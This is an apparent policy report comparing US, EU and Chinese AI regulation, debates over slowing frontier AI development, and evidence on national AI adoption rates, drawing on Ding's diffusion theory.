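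Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, seems to hold a similar view. The New Indian Express quotes him as saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". On this view, the months just before AI can automate research are the worst time to slow down.

Amodei most wants to slow down if AI self-improvement is powerful, which is also when slowing down would sacrifice the most. He and his opponents both believe that self-improvement could be very powerful, but he worries more that nobody will be able to control the result. If they are wrong and it turns out to be weak, slowing down would sacrifice little but would also be less necessary. The arithmetic above also assumes that the leader keeps control of its AI and that the rival can't copy or steal it, neither of which is certain.

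### A gift to China?

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days. He called warnings about AI safety a "sick conspiracy", as Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) thought Trump's instincts were right.

The argument that an American slowdown would give China time has some merit, because Beijing has rejected a slowdown and Chinese labs could keep working at full speed. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, China would gain less time than the slowdown lasts, but nobody has measured how much less.

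Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would stop mattering. He doubts that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh them.

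Other critics accept the need for caution but doubt that companies should be in charge of it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown agreed among the leading companies could protect them from new competitors as well as protecting the public from AI. The risks are real even if the companies might be acting out of self-interest, but that possibility is a good reason for someone else to set the limits and check how the companies use the extra time.

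### Slower and further ahead at once

Amodei asks the United States to slow AI development and widen its lead over China. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, which it said could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. These aims are compatible if Washington expects to slow down alone, because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown.

They conflict if it wants China to slow down too. The New Indian Express applies the KU Leuven model and classes Amodei's plan as Subversion, where the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake. The newspaper points out that, in the model, the laggard stops racing when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. It adds that Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

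Any joint limit would also need a way to catch cheating. Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improvement to SALT, the American-Soviet arms talks that capped missile numbers. Countries can count missiles by satellite, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. In 1963 governments dealt with a similar problem by banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, while still allowing underground tests.

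AI has no obvious equivalent of an atmospheric nuclear test, which other countries can detect from a distance, so inspectors would have to check what the chips were being used for. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI and the industry to develop ways of doing this, and to build one data centre whose work outsiders could verify completely.

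## Rules on developers: Europe, China and the American states

Lawmakers write most AI rules to prevent discrimination, to protect privacy or, in China, to control what chatbots tell people about politics, not to slow companies down. Critics say the rules slow companies down anyway and make their country fall behind in AI. They usually cite the European Union, which regulated early and has no leading model. They seldom mention China, which has made companies register public chatbots with the government since 2023 and has the second-best models in the world.

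### Europe fell behind first

The EU's AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few uses and sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

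| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with no duties for companies yet |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on some uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit |
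| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

Europe was behind before any of these dates. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 17 months before the Act entered into force, and Epoch AI finds no model from an EU company at the frontier since then. Stanford HAI estimates that private investment in AI in 2023 was $67.2 billion in the United States and $3.8 billion in Britain, which attracted more than any EU country.

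The shortage of compute probably began early too. At the German pace of about 42 months from approval to running chips, a data centre that opened in August 2026 would have received approval around February 2023. Part of today's shortage therefore comes from data centres that nobody started before the Act became law.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed the Act in April 2021, so investors had some warning. But OpenAI had already released GPT-3 by then, and the first draft contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. The Act can't have caused a lag that began before it, though it may have lengthened the lag since.

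The Act also covers any company that sells in the EU, so an American lab has to meet the same duties there as a French one. The French lab still bears a heavier burden if most of its customers are European, because it can't spread the cost over sales elsewhere or leave its European launch until last.

### Products that arrived late

Europeans get some AI products later than Americans. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which campaigns against heavy regulation, says companies have switched off many advanced AI features in Europe. Four well-known cases show which laws were involved.

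| Product | What happened | Law |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023 | Data protection |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, four months after its first release | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta AI | Reached the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its first American release | Data protection |

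The data protection law dates from 2018, and the Digital Markets Act regulates the largest technology platforms. All four delays began before any duty under the AI Act applied, so repealing the Act wouldn't have prevented them. They held up the sale of American products and did not slow European labs.

The companies' explanations call for some caution. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act while it was fighting the EU over that law. The update that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so part of the wait may have been for translation.

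Bard's delay in the EU seems to have depended more on the regulator than on the wording of the law. Britain kept nearly the same data protection law after it left the EU, yet Bard launched there on the same day as in the United States. In the EU, Ireland's data protection regulator objected that Google had told it too little about privacy, and Google postponed the launch there.

### Why the EU postponed its own rules

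The EU gives two main reasons for the Digital Omnibus. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would check compliance. The EU acknowledges in the regulation that these delays had made the burden of complying "heavier than expected".

The remedy also came late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025, and the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. By then, a careful company would already have paid for much of the work needed to comply.

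The Commission had wanted the duties to start at most six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Parliament and the member governments rejected this and chose fixed dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same problem in 2027.

The case against postponement is that people rejected by software for a job or a loan must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. Some will wait longer, because a system that first goes on sale before the new deadline does not have to meet the duties until its design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, while a rival that launches in January 2028 must meet them at once.

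Some postponement was hard to avoid, since companies can't follow standards that don't exist. But it does little for Europe's position at the frontier. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the duties on general-purpose models stay in force, and those are the ones that affect frontier developers. The extra time mostly helps companies that sell or use AI for particular jobs.

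### How China approves chatbots

Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to complete two filings, one for the algorithm and one for the service. The algorithm filing goes to the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the service filing goes to its provincial offices (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a report from the security company Recorded Future, describes the algorithm filing as probably a formality. For the service filing, officials at two levels of government test the service, which can take months, and may require changes before they approve it.

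China's rules apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and avoid banned content, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). An app that only calls an already approved model needs a simpler registration with local officials.

Qian, in *China’s AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 filings and found that the wait for a new model is usually two to five months. A company can apply only once the model is finished, so the wait can't overlap with training the way a lab's own final tests might.

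Approvals have grown quickly. The early totals below come from the regulator, as reported by Cui (2025), and the later ones from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), ABC Color and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Date | Generative AI services approved so far |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
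| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

Local officials had also registered 955 apps that use approved models. Officials approved 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. The regulator's notice doesn't list refusals, so the totals don't show how many companies failed or gave up. They are also a poor measure of innovation, because many cities pay companies to file. Qian found one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing, and suspects that some companies file mainly for the money.

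### How Chinese labs kept up

Chinese labs have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average under this system, in large part because it leaves so much unregulated.

Companies usually file a family of models only once. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear in the register as a single entry, Qian explains, and hardly anyone has refiled after an update. A lab may therefore wait several months for its first model but not for later ones. The register also leaves out research, tools that companies build for their own staff, and services they offer abroad. The government's first draft of the rules, in 2023, would have covered research and development, but the final version does not.

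In the terms used earlier for the effect of a delay, T is a few months for each family of models, and q, the share by which the delay slows development, is close to zero because the lab can work on its next model while officials test the previous one. A system that reviewed every new model, like the "FDA for AI" that David Sacks warned about, could set developers back much further, and China's experience is weak evidence about such a system.

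Chinese labs do lose some performance by complying with the rules. DeepSeek filtered contentious material out of the training data for its V2 model and reported that V2 did slightly worse on questions tied to particular cultures. On a widely used test of general knowledge, V2 matched or beat its competitors in most subjects but trailed in one on morality, where DeepSeek said the questions mainly reflected American values. Recorded Future cites this as a sign that the rules impair public models' abilities, but the loss DeepSeek described was small and confined to a few subjects.

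Companies can also add the censorship at the end. An employee of a leading Beijing start-up told the Financial Times that the company's underlying model was "very, very uninhibited" and so needed careful filtering. Some companies put a separate layer on top of the model that replaces sensitive answers with refusals. This takes staff time and computing power, but it does not limit how capable the lab can make the underlying model.

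The burden may be heavier for foreign companies. Apple Intelligence launched in the United States in October 2024. The Chinese regulator approved the local version only on 8 July 2026, according to IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026), and Chinese customers were still waiting for it in mid-October. The filing number contains what looks like the date 16 June 2025. If that marks an earlier stage in the process, the approval took more than a year. Apple also had to find a local partner for the Chinese version, and chose Alibaba, so it isn't clear how much of the wait was due to the regulator.

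Enforcement has been patchy. Lianhe Zaobao, a Singapore newspaper, reported in December 2026 that Chinese police had inspected companies with registered AI services and found problems with training data at more than 60% of them. More than 200 services lacked the required security certification or tests. The rules are evidently less strict in practice than on paper, which would also make them easier for companies to operate under.

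China's record therefore shows that a country can stay close to the frontier while requiring companies to get approval before they launch a chatbot. Approval may still have slowed Chinese labs. Without it, they might have been six months behind instead of seven, and we can't tell from the gap alone. They were also following a leader, which helps a country make up lost time.

### Fifty sets of rules

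The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so states have written their own. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law (*$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws*, 2025). Opponents call these laws a patchwork. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argue that a company operating nationwide must follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, and that the patchwork threatens America's lead in AI.

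Both counts overstate the burden on developers, because most bills fail and many laws cover narrow subjects such as faked sexual images. Only four states had a general AI law by August 2025, according to the Common Sense Institute (2025), a business-friendly think tank in Colorado.

Critics of the patchwork want federal pre-emption, a national rule that overrides state laws. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes Trump's November 2025 declaration that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Congress and the administration have tried several routes to pre-emption.

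| Date | Attempt | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | A similar clause in the annual defence bill | Republican leaders left it out |
| December 2025 | An executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws, and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | The department joined the fight against Colorado's law |
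| March 2026 | A White House request that Congress pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law so far |
| July 2026 | A proposal by the Federal Trade Commission to treat laws like Colorado's as overridden where they conflict with federal rules | Privacy campaigners say the commission has no such power |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill | One of its sponsors wants to let stricter state laws stand |

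Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) cover this history. Resistance came from both parties. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents of the ten-year ban.

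The FRONTIER Act is much narrower than the earlier attempts. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one sponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed turning it into a "floor", so that states could set stricter rules but not weaker ones. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so a floor now looks likelier than a ban. A floor would leave in place much of the variation between states that companies complain about.

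Differences between state rules can cause problems for companies. At a debate in December, CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, pointed to states that require websites to check users' ages while limiting the personal information the sites may collect to do it (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company can't solve that by following the strictest rule. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states can test different approaches for Congress to learn from, and objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

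But state laws on frontier developers have so far added paperwork without adding waiting time. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He thought stricter rules written too early would probably have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic can handle the paperwork more easily than a small rival can, so its support doesn't prove that such laws are easy for everyone to comply with.

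### Where the cost figures come from

The most widely repeated figures concern a law that Colorado passed in 2024. It required companies that used AI in decisions about things such as jobs, loans and housing to assess the risk of discrimination and to let people appeal those decisions. The Common Sense Institute estimated the law's effects in 2030 by feeding several assumptions into an economic model.

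| Assumption | Jobs lost | GDP lost |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in venture capital falls by 17% | 328 | $61 million |
| Growth in venture capital falls by 39.6% | 764 | $143 million |
| Growth in the whole technology sector falls by about 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Production costs rise by 1% in six industries that use AI | about 40,000 | over $4 billion |

The percentages for venture capital come from a study of Europe after its data protection law took effect in 2018. That law covered all personal data in 28 countries, so it is a rough guide to an AI law in one American state. The third row applies the same 40% to the entire technology sector, which raises the job losses about fortyfold. The 1% in the last row is also an assumption, which the institute chose to show that even a small cost could have large effects.

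These assumptions became harder to see as others reused the figures. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity", though the 1% was an input to its model. They scaled it up to the whole country and got as many as 713,000 lost jobs and $53.7 billion in lost GDP by 2030. The Colorado Sun opinion article *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) cites the 30,000 jobs as "one estimate" without mentioning the 40% assumption.

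Even at face value, the national figure of $53.7 billion is about 0.15% of the GDP that CCIA's table gives for 2030. At 1.8% annual growth, the official forecast that CCIA uses, the economy would make that up in about a month. The figure doesn't translate into months of lead in frontier models, because the law mostly affected companies that use AI to make decisions about people.

Nobody can now check the forecast, because Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. The state had delayed the start from February to June 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April, and the governor signed a replacement in May. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026) describes the new duties, which start in January 2027. Companies must tell people when an automated system helps to make an important decision about them, explain a bad outcome within 30 days, and offer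 a human review. The old law might still have driven some companies away. The Colorado Sun article attributes a "tech-exodus" to it, but showing that would require comparing Colorado with similar states over the same period.

CCIA's figure of $600 billion in federal savings from pre-emption by 2035 depends on an even larger assumption, that AI would add nothing to the economy if states kept their laws. CCIA took an estimate from Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035, and credited the whole gain to pre-emption. It then counted 17.3% of the extra GDP as tax revenue, which comes to $561 billion over ten years. If state laws held back a tenth of AI's benefits, the same calculation would give $56 billion.

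The other $39 billion comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA assumed that uniform rules would make contractors use AI 20% more, and multiplied this by the 15% gain in workers' productivity from AI found in its own survey. In another version, Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, put the total saving at no more than $269 billion.

None of these figures measures the hours or money that companies have spent complying with an AI law. Crenshaw and Richards cite the closest figure, an estimate that new California rules on privacy and cybersecurity, as well as automated decisions, will cost a small business there nearly $16,000 a year. A cost like that could deter a small company from using AI, but it would make no difference to a lab that spends billions on chips.

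### What a better test would look like

Stricter rules don't consistently go with worse results across the three cases. China requires approval and comes second, Europe has the broadest law and trails both, and the United States leads with few national rules. But American companies have far more money and compute than Chinese ones, and Europe has 24 official languages and less compute than either country. With so few cases and such large differences between them, rules could matter a good deal and still not show up in the ranking.

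Comparisons inside one country or region would be more informative. Between December 2027 and August 2028, the EU's high-risk duties will apply to hiring software but not yet to AI inside medical devices. Researchers could track how quickly each kind of product reaches the market before, during and after those eight months. Companies will prepare for the rules, and some will release products early to beat the deadline, so the comparison would have to start well before December 2027.

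Researchers could also follow the drug lag studies by listing a few hundred AI products and recording when each went on sale in the United States, Britain, the EU and China. Britain is especially useful because it has nearly the same data protection law as the EU but not the AI Act or the Digital Markets Act. If a product reached Britain on time but the EU late, data protection law alone probably did not cause the delay. The Chinese regulator could help by publishing application dates alongside approval dates, as well as the applications that failed.

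Launch dates would still measure only when customers got a product. To find out whether a rule slowed research, researchers would have to ask labs to log the staff time they spent on compliance and any training runs they postponed. A law such as the FRONTIER Act would make such a study possible, because developers just below its compute threshold could be compared with those just above it, unless many of them deliberately kept their models below the threshold.

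Colorado's new law, which applies from 1 January 2027, offers the earliest opportunity to study the effects of such rules. Researchers could compare the use of AI in hiring and lending there with its use in a neighbouring state that has no such law. They would need figures from before that date.

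## Diffusion: whether a frontier lead is the right thing to count

Colorado's new law and Europe's high-risk duties cover AI used for particular tasks, such as screening job applicants or assessing loans. They have almost no effect on which country builds the best model, so anyone who measures national success by how many months a country leads at the frontier can largely ignore them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the frontier is the wrong thing to measure. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gains power from a technology such as electricity by spreading it through the economy, and that inventing it first matters much less.

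### Three industrial revolutions

Ding's theory concerns general-purpose technologies, which have uses in nearly every industry. He argues that the country that adopts one most widely becomes more productive than its rivals for decades and can eventually turn that wealth into military and political influence. He thinks a large supply of ordinary engineers and technicians who can fit the technology to each firm's needs helps adoption most. His book covers three periods.

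| Period | Who led in famous science or industries | Who came out ahead | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First industrial revolution | France had excellent scientists and engineering schools | Britain | It had more mechanics who could build, install and repair iron machinery |
| Second | Germany dominated chemicals, especially dyes | United States | Machine tools spread through its factories, and its colleges trained many mechanical engineers |
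| Third | Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips | United States | Computers spread further through its economy, and it trained more software engineers |

German dye-makers and Japanese chipmakers led the world, but dyes and memory chips made up a small part of the economy. Nearly every American factory, by contrast, could use machine tools.

Such technologies have spread slowly. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors still drove less than 5% of American factory machinery in 1899, and didn't pass half until around 1920. Factory owners who replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor saved little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

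Ding claims less than some people who cite him assume. He asks how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did, and he told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he wasn't offering a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power.

Other scholars still put invention first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who says great powers have historically come to dominate through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Three cases can't easily settle the question, particularly because Britain and the United States were also strong inventors when they rose. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because people need only a phone to use a chatbot, whereas factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors.

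### China's "diffusion deficit"

In a 2023 article, Ding argued that China had a "diffusion deficit" because it ranked high for research and patents but much lower on measures such as firms' use of digital technology and links between universities and industry. He compared China with the Soviet Union, whose scientists alarmed Washington with Sputnik but whose factories were slow to adopt new methods.

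However, China adopts some technologies extremely fast. It installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year, and mobile payments and electric cars spread there sooner than in the United States. Its diffusion deficit may therefore be larger in offices and small firms than in big factories, where the government most wants to use AI.

Ding's theory and his article on China together imply that the United States also has the advantage in diffusion. Yet people often cite the theory as a reason to worry that China is winning. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, for example, describes the United States as running sprints and China as running a marathon. Anyone who thinks China will win the marathon needs separate evidence that Chinese firms are now adopting AI faster than American ones.

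### What slow adoption does to the cost of a delay

Suppose the share of a country's firms that use AI grows by eight percentage points a year. A one-off delay of three months to the newest models leaves that share at most two points lower than it would have been. A rule that slows adoption by a quarter also leaves it two points lower after the first year, but the gap then grows by two points every year. After four years, the country is eight points, or a full year, behind.

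The first delay would probably cause a loss of less than two points, because a firm still working out how to use last year's model can carry on without this month's. This is why pacing seems to do little harm under Ding's theory. A lab that slows its research and moves chips to running existing models might even speed up adoption.

Rules on particular uses of AI look likely to slow adoption more. They include duties to assess hiring software, explain a refused loan or have a doctor check an AI's advice. But such rules can also speed adoption up if they make patients and customers more willing to accept AI. China's approval system exempts tools that companies build for their own staff, so it leaves alone much of the adoption that Ding cares about.

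Firms have other reasons to be slow. Microsoft surveyed 20,000 workers who use AI, across ten countries, and Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026) reports the results. The benefits workers perceived were more than twice as strongly linked to factors such as company culture and managers' support as to the workers' own attitudes and habits. This is modest evidence because the workers judged the benefits themselves, but it fits the story of the electric motor.

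Better models also bring in new users. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) partly credits models' improved Japanese for a rise in the share of people in Japan who use AI, from 16.7% in the first half of 2025 to 22.5% in early 2026. Accuracy on Japanese professional exams had risen from about 51% to more than 90%. New abilities spread even faster in programming. Developers uploaded code changes to GitHub, which Microsoft owns, 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than a year earlier. A frontier delay can therefore slow adoption too, probably most among programmers.

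### How many people use AI

Microsoft publishes the widest comparison between countries, estimating the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at all during a given period. The table combines Microsoft's own figures for 2025 with later ones from Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* and, for South Korea, ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*.

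| Country | First half of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 73.3% | 13.9 |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 64.3% | 5.7 |
| France | 40.9% | 49.6% | 8.7 |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 40.6% | 14.7 |
| United States | 26.3% | 33.0% | 6.7 |
| Germany | 26.5% | 32.3% | 5.8 |
| World | 15.1% | 18.8% | 3.7 |

The United States ranks 21st in AI use. The backward-looking gap can be measured for use as well as for test scores. Britain's usage rate had already reached 36.4% in the first half of 2025, so by mid-2026 the United States was more than a year behind Britain, a longer lag than China's at the frontier. Yet Britain builds far fewer leading models than the United States.

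France, Ireland and Germany all follow EU rules, but France and Ireland are far ahead of the United States in AI use, while Germany is slightly behind. European regulation evidently hasn't stopped people from using chatbots. This is weak evidence of how the rules affect companies that want to use AI in hiring or lending, where the strictest duties haven't started yet.

The measure has serious limits. Somebody who asked one question in three months counts as much as a programmer who uses AI all day. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that the estimates come mainly from Windows computers and Microsoft products such as Bing and Copilot, and only partly capture Apple devices. Microsoft then adjusts the estimates for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population.

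Anthropic has published a different index, which divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people. In September 2025, the ratio was about seven for Israel, between four and five for Singapore and about 3.6 for the United States. The ranking partly reflects how much people in each country prefer Claude to other AI models, and China is missing because Anthropic doesn't sell there.

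### China: 16% or more than 50%

Microsoft put China's share of users at 16.4% in early 2026, up only 0.1 percentage points from late 2025. The China Internet Network Information Center, the official body that counts internet users, says that more than half the population uses generative AI. Its count rose from 602 million users at the end of 2025 to more than 700 million in June 2026, according to the Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million*.

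The Chinese figure is probably much more accurate. China has about 970 million people aged 15 to 64, so Microsoft's share implies roughly 160 million users, but ByteDance's chatbot alone has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours. Microsoft can't see most of what Chinese people do on their phones. According to ETN, Microsoft plans to cover more AI services in its next edition and expects China's share to rise.

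The official total is also an estimate (王, 2026, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*), and it doesn't measure how much people benefit from AI. Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) reports that 76% of users ask AI questions, 48% use it for images or videos, and 38% use it to work with text. These uses help people, but they are much smaller changes than reorganizing a factory.

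### AI Plus: 80% or 30%

Through its AI Plus programme, China aims to spread AI across its economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Ministries have since added their own targets. *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists some for software by 2028, including AI development platforms at more than 20,000 large software companies and 100 flagship AI agents.

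On 1 December 2026, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported that AI's penetration rate in "key industries" had passed 80%, citing the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. But Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) cited an industry ministry official who put adoption at just over 30% among larger manufacturers, meaning those with annual revenue of more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million). The 30% figure therefore leaves out the smallest firms, which probably use AI least.

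The two figures can both be right if they count different things, and Xinhua doesn't define "penetration". If there were ten industries with a hundred firms each, and one firm in each of eight industries used AI, AI would have reached 80% of the industries and 0.8% of the firms. The planning agency may mean something stricter, but its 80% is not a reliable figure for the share of Chinese companies that use AI.

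Qian thinks many claims about China's AI advantage make this kind of error, mistaking ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole picture. Xinhua's article does both. It says China has set up more than 30 national pilot bases, but the one it describes, for industrial software in Jinan, is still being built and will test 20 uses of AI. Global Times, though state-backed, mentions that high costs and scattered uses still hold back large-scale adoption.

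Western figures on AI use by firms depend just as much on definitions. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten staff used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about a tenth said yes. In late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and the share rose to about a sixth. The new wording raised measured adoption by more than a year or two of real growth might have. These figures are therefore a poor basis for ranking China, Europe and the United States.

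### Free models and paying customers

Chinese companies do well at getting developers abroad to use their models. Chan told Congress that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers also base more new models on Chinese models than on American ones. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called fast, capable and inexpensive.

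A firm that can do a job equally well with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 or OpenAI's largest GPT-5.6 model saves about 85% per output token by choosing the Chinese one. A company can also run an open-weight model on its own servers and pay the developer nothing, although it still has to pay for the servers.

Download counts exaggerate this success. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) cites the industry ministry for that figure, which is more than one download for every person on Earth. Most of these downloads must come from automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly. The number of models that developers build on Chinese ones is a better indicator, because building on a model takes more effort than downloading it.

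The official Chinese report on users also says that the top six models on a leading global usage ranking were all Chinese. Such rankings usually count tokens, and cheap models attract heavy use.

Revenue figures suggest the opposite. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users. Anthropic says large businesses use open-weight models less than closed ones, a claim that serves its interests but is consistent with the revenue figures.

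However, revenue understates China's reach. When a bank in Kenya runs Qwen on its own computers, Alibaba may earn nothing, but the bank still benefits and its engineers learn to work with Chinese tools. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* found that DeepSeek had spread widely in China, Russia, Iran and parts of Africa. Chinese cloud companies are expanding in many of the same markets, and Rapley notes that Beijing offers its AI regulations as a model to countries that adopt Chinese AI.

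### Losing the market while winning the benchmark

One conclusion is that the United States could keep the best models and still lose the AI competition. This could happen if other countries ran their offices and factories on cheap Chinese models, and if Chinese industry got more from a six-month-old model than American industry got from the newest one. Even Anthropic, which thinks the frontier matters most, accepts that China could overcome a deficit in "intelligence" by putting AI into its economy and security services faster and selling it cheaply around the world.

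The evidence for this is still thin. Chinese labs get many downloads but little of the revenue, and most larger Chinese manufacturers don't use AI yet. The argument is better supported for the United States, which leads in models but is a year behind Britain in the share of people who use them.

Losing market share could also shorten the frontier lead, because sales pay for chips. If American labs lost half their revenue to Chinese rivals and halved their compute, they would lose about 3.25 months of lead at the Institute for Progress's rate. That is more than they would lose from most proposed release delays. But Chinese labs seem unlikely to take half the market while they are so short of chips to serve customers.

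### Why the frontier might matter more

The opposite conclusion is that a few uses of frontier AI matter more than all its uses in offices and factories. Anthropic lists four areas of competition: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic changes AI brings. It ranks capability first because it expects capability to drive adoption and decide military advantage.

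Its main example is hacking. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and they didn't have to retrain a workforce or rebuild anything first. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had reached that level before an American one, the Communist Party could have used the model to get further into American infrastructure. It thinks a state could deploy new military abilities of this kind "in weeks, not years".

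Automated research is the other example. If AI speeds up AI development, an early lead could grow before most firms have finished their first AI pilot project.

Ding's history doesn't refute either point, because it concerns productivity across whole economies, while a hacking team is a single organisation that already knows what it wants to do. But the Firefox example also partly supports him, because finding a flaw protects nobody until people install the fix. A hospital that takes a year to update its software gets little from a six-month American lead.

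So the right measure depends on what a government is worried about. Measuring a lead in months at the frontier makes sense for cyberattacks but works poorly for economic growth over the next twenty years, unless automated research makes the frontier move so fast that nobody can catch up.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

Better data could narrow the disagreement, and some of it wouldn't be hard to collect.

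| What to measure | Wide use matters more if | The frontier matters more if |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity in countries that use AI heavily but build few top models, such as France and Singapore | Their industries pull ahead of similar American ones | American industries gain more despite lower use |
| Firms that get a new model several months after their rivals | They catch up within a year or so | They stay behind |
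| Software flaws that Mythos found, at the time a Chinese model matches it | Many are still open | Owners have fixed most of them |
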